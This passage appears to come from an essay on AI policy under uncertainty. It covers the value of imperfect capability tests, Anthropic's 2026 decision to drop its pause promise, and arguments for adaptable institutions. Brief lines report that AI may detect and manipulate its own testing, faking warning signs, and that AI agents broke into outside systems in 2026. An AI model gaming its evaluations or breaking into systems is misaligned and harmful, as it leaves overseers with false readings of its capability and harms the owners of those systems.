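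The first regret table can show how much value a capability test loses when its results are unreliable. Suppose again that only low and high capability are possible, and that the chance of high is one in three. Without a test, the ministry's best option is to prepare, at an expected cost of 23.3. If a perfect test came early enough, the ministry could wait when capability was low and halt when it was high. The expected cost would then be 10, so the test would be worth 13.3. Now suppose the test is wrong one time in five, whichever capability the AI has. The ministry should still halt after a "high" result and wait after a "low" one, but the expected cost is now 18.7, so the test is worth only 4.7, almost two-thirds less than a perfect one.

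In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

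If Anthropic's argument is right, the loss from halting in the first regret table is too low. The table sets it at 30 in every case, but a company that halts alone may lose its business and suffer the disaster anyway. If the loss were 90 at high capability, the worst regret from halting would be 40, compared with 10 from preparing. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that would lose money by pausing. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

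Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It describes them as public goals, not hard commitments. It also promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It keeps some commitments that apply only if it is confident its competitors are doing the same. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

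Anthropic kept the safeguards it could manage by itself but dropped its promise to pause, which would have been a far greater burden. Anyone relying on such a promise should therefore consider how much the company would have to give up to keep it. A law that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

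Outside judges would still need clear tests. The February policy has a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so even if they used the same baseline as the threshold, the company could be well short of it or well past it. The policy also warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. The system under test might therefore fake a signpost, as Dewar and colleagues worried enemies might.

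### Adaptable institutions

Some critics think planners should spend less effort imagining futures and more on building institutions that can cope with surprises. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, makes this case for the US military in *Driving in the Dark* (2011). He accepts that people will always make predictions and that using several scenarios is good practice. But he expects long-term predictions to keep failing, and he wants the military to "prepare to be unprepared".

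Danzig recommends making decisions faster, postponing some, and buying equipment that soldiers can adapt or that the military will soon replace. He also wants factories that can switch products quickly, and competition between different solutions. Planners need recommendations like these because scenarios can help them compare strategies but, as he says, don't supply the strategies.

His main example is the delay in sending mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq. Roadside bombs caused 50 to 80 per cent of American deaths there from mid-2005 to early 2008. The main types of bomb were apparent by 2005, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for the vehicles. One reason was that military leaders hoped such wars would be short and saw little use for the vehicles afterwards. The military already had its signpost, so more imaginative scenarios might not have helped. A faster purchasing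 system might not have helped much either, because the people in charge didn't want the vehicles.

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann goes further than Danzig and argues that preparing doesn't require any knowledge of the future. Firefighters can train for an aeroplane hitting a nuclear power station, and learner drivers can expect a child to follow a ball into the road, because versions of these events have happened before. Nordmann wants institutions that learn quickly, watch what new technologies are doing and study how earlier ones turned out. He thinks focusing on the future can even make people less alert, and gives the example of fracking, an old idea that surprised energy experts who were watching for the latest breakthroughs.

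By this standard, governments can now train for AI agents that break into outside systems, because several did so in 2026. The standard would rule out training for superintelligence, since Nordmann thinks nobody can anticipate a world that differs profoundly from this one. But what has a precedent changes over time, and a government that had waited for one would have started training for runaway agents only after the first break-ins. RAND's players had discussed the problem a year earlier, in a scenario that Nordmann might well have dismissed.

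### If capabilities jump

Adaptation works only if institutions can change quickly enough. Suppose a government takes two years to respond to a new capability, roughly as long as the Pentagon took over the vehicles. If METR's time horizons double every seven months, as they did until 2024, they grow about 11-fold in that time, or 64-fold at the more recent pace of four months. The government's response may then be designed for AI that is no longer in use.

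Some institutions can move much faster. Danzig describes a US military research programme that showed it could produce a million doses of vaccine against an unknown virus within 16 weeks. A quantity that doubles every four months doesn't quite double in that time. The programme could respond so quickly because it had already developed a production method that works for many viruses. To prepare this way, its managers had to imagine that a new virus would come without knowing which one.

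Adaptable institutions need to imagine some futures so they can decide what kinds of surprise to prepare for. RAND's players wanted experts who can analyse an unfamiliar model. Such experts would be useful against many different AIs, but would probably do little against one that could go from harmless to stronger than every government within a week. Nobody would have time to adapt to that, so a government that thinks it likely enough has to act before seeing any proof and stop such an AI from being built.

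Governments can also try to gain time by slowing AI development, which Dewar would call a shaping action. If AI's time horizon doubled every twelve months instead of every four, it would grow fourfold during a two-year response instead of 64-fold. This would help only if every leading developer slowed down, and Anthropic cited that problem as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.
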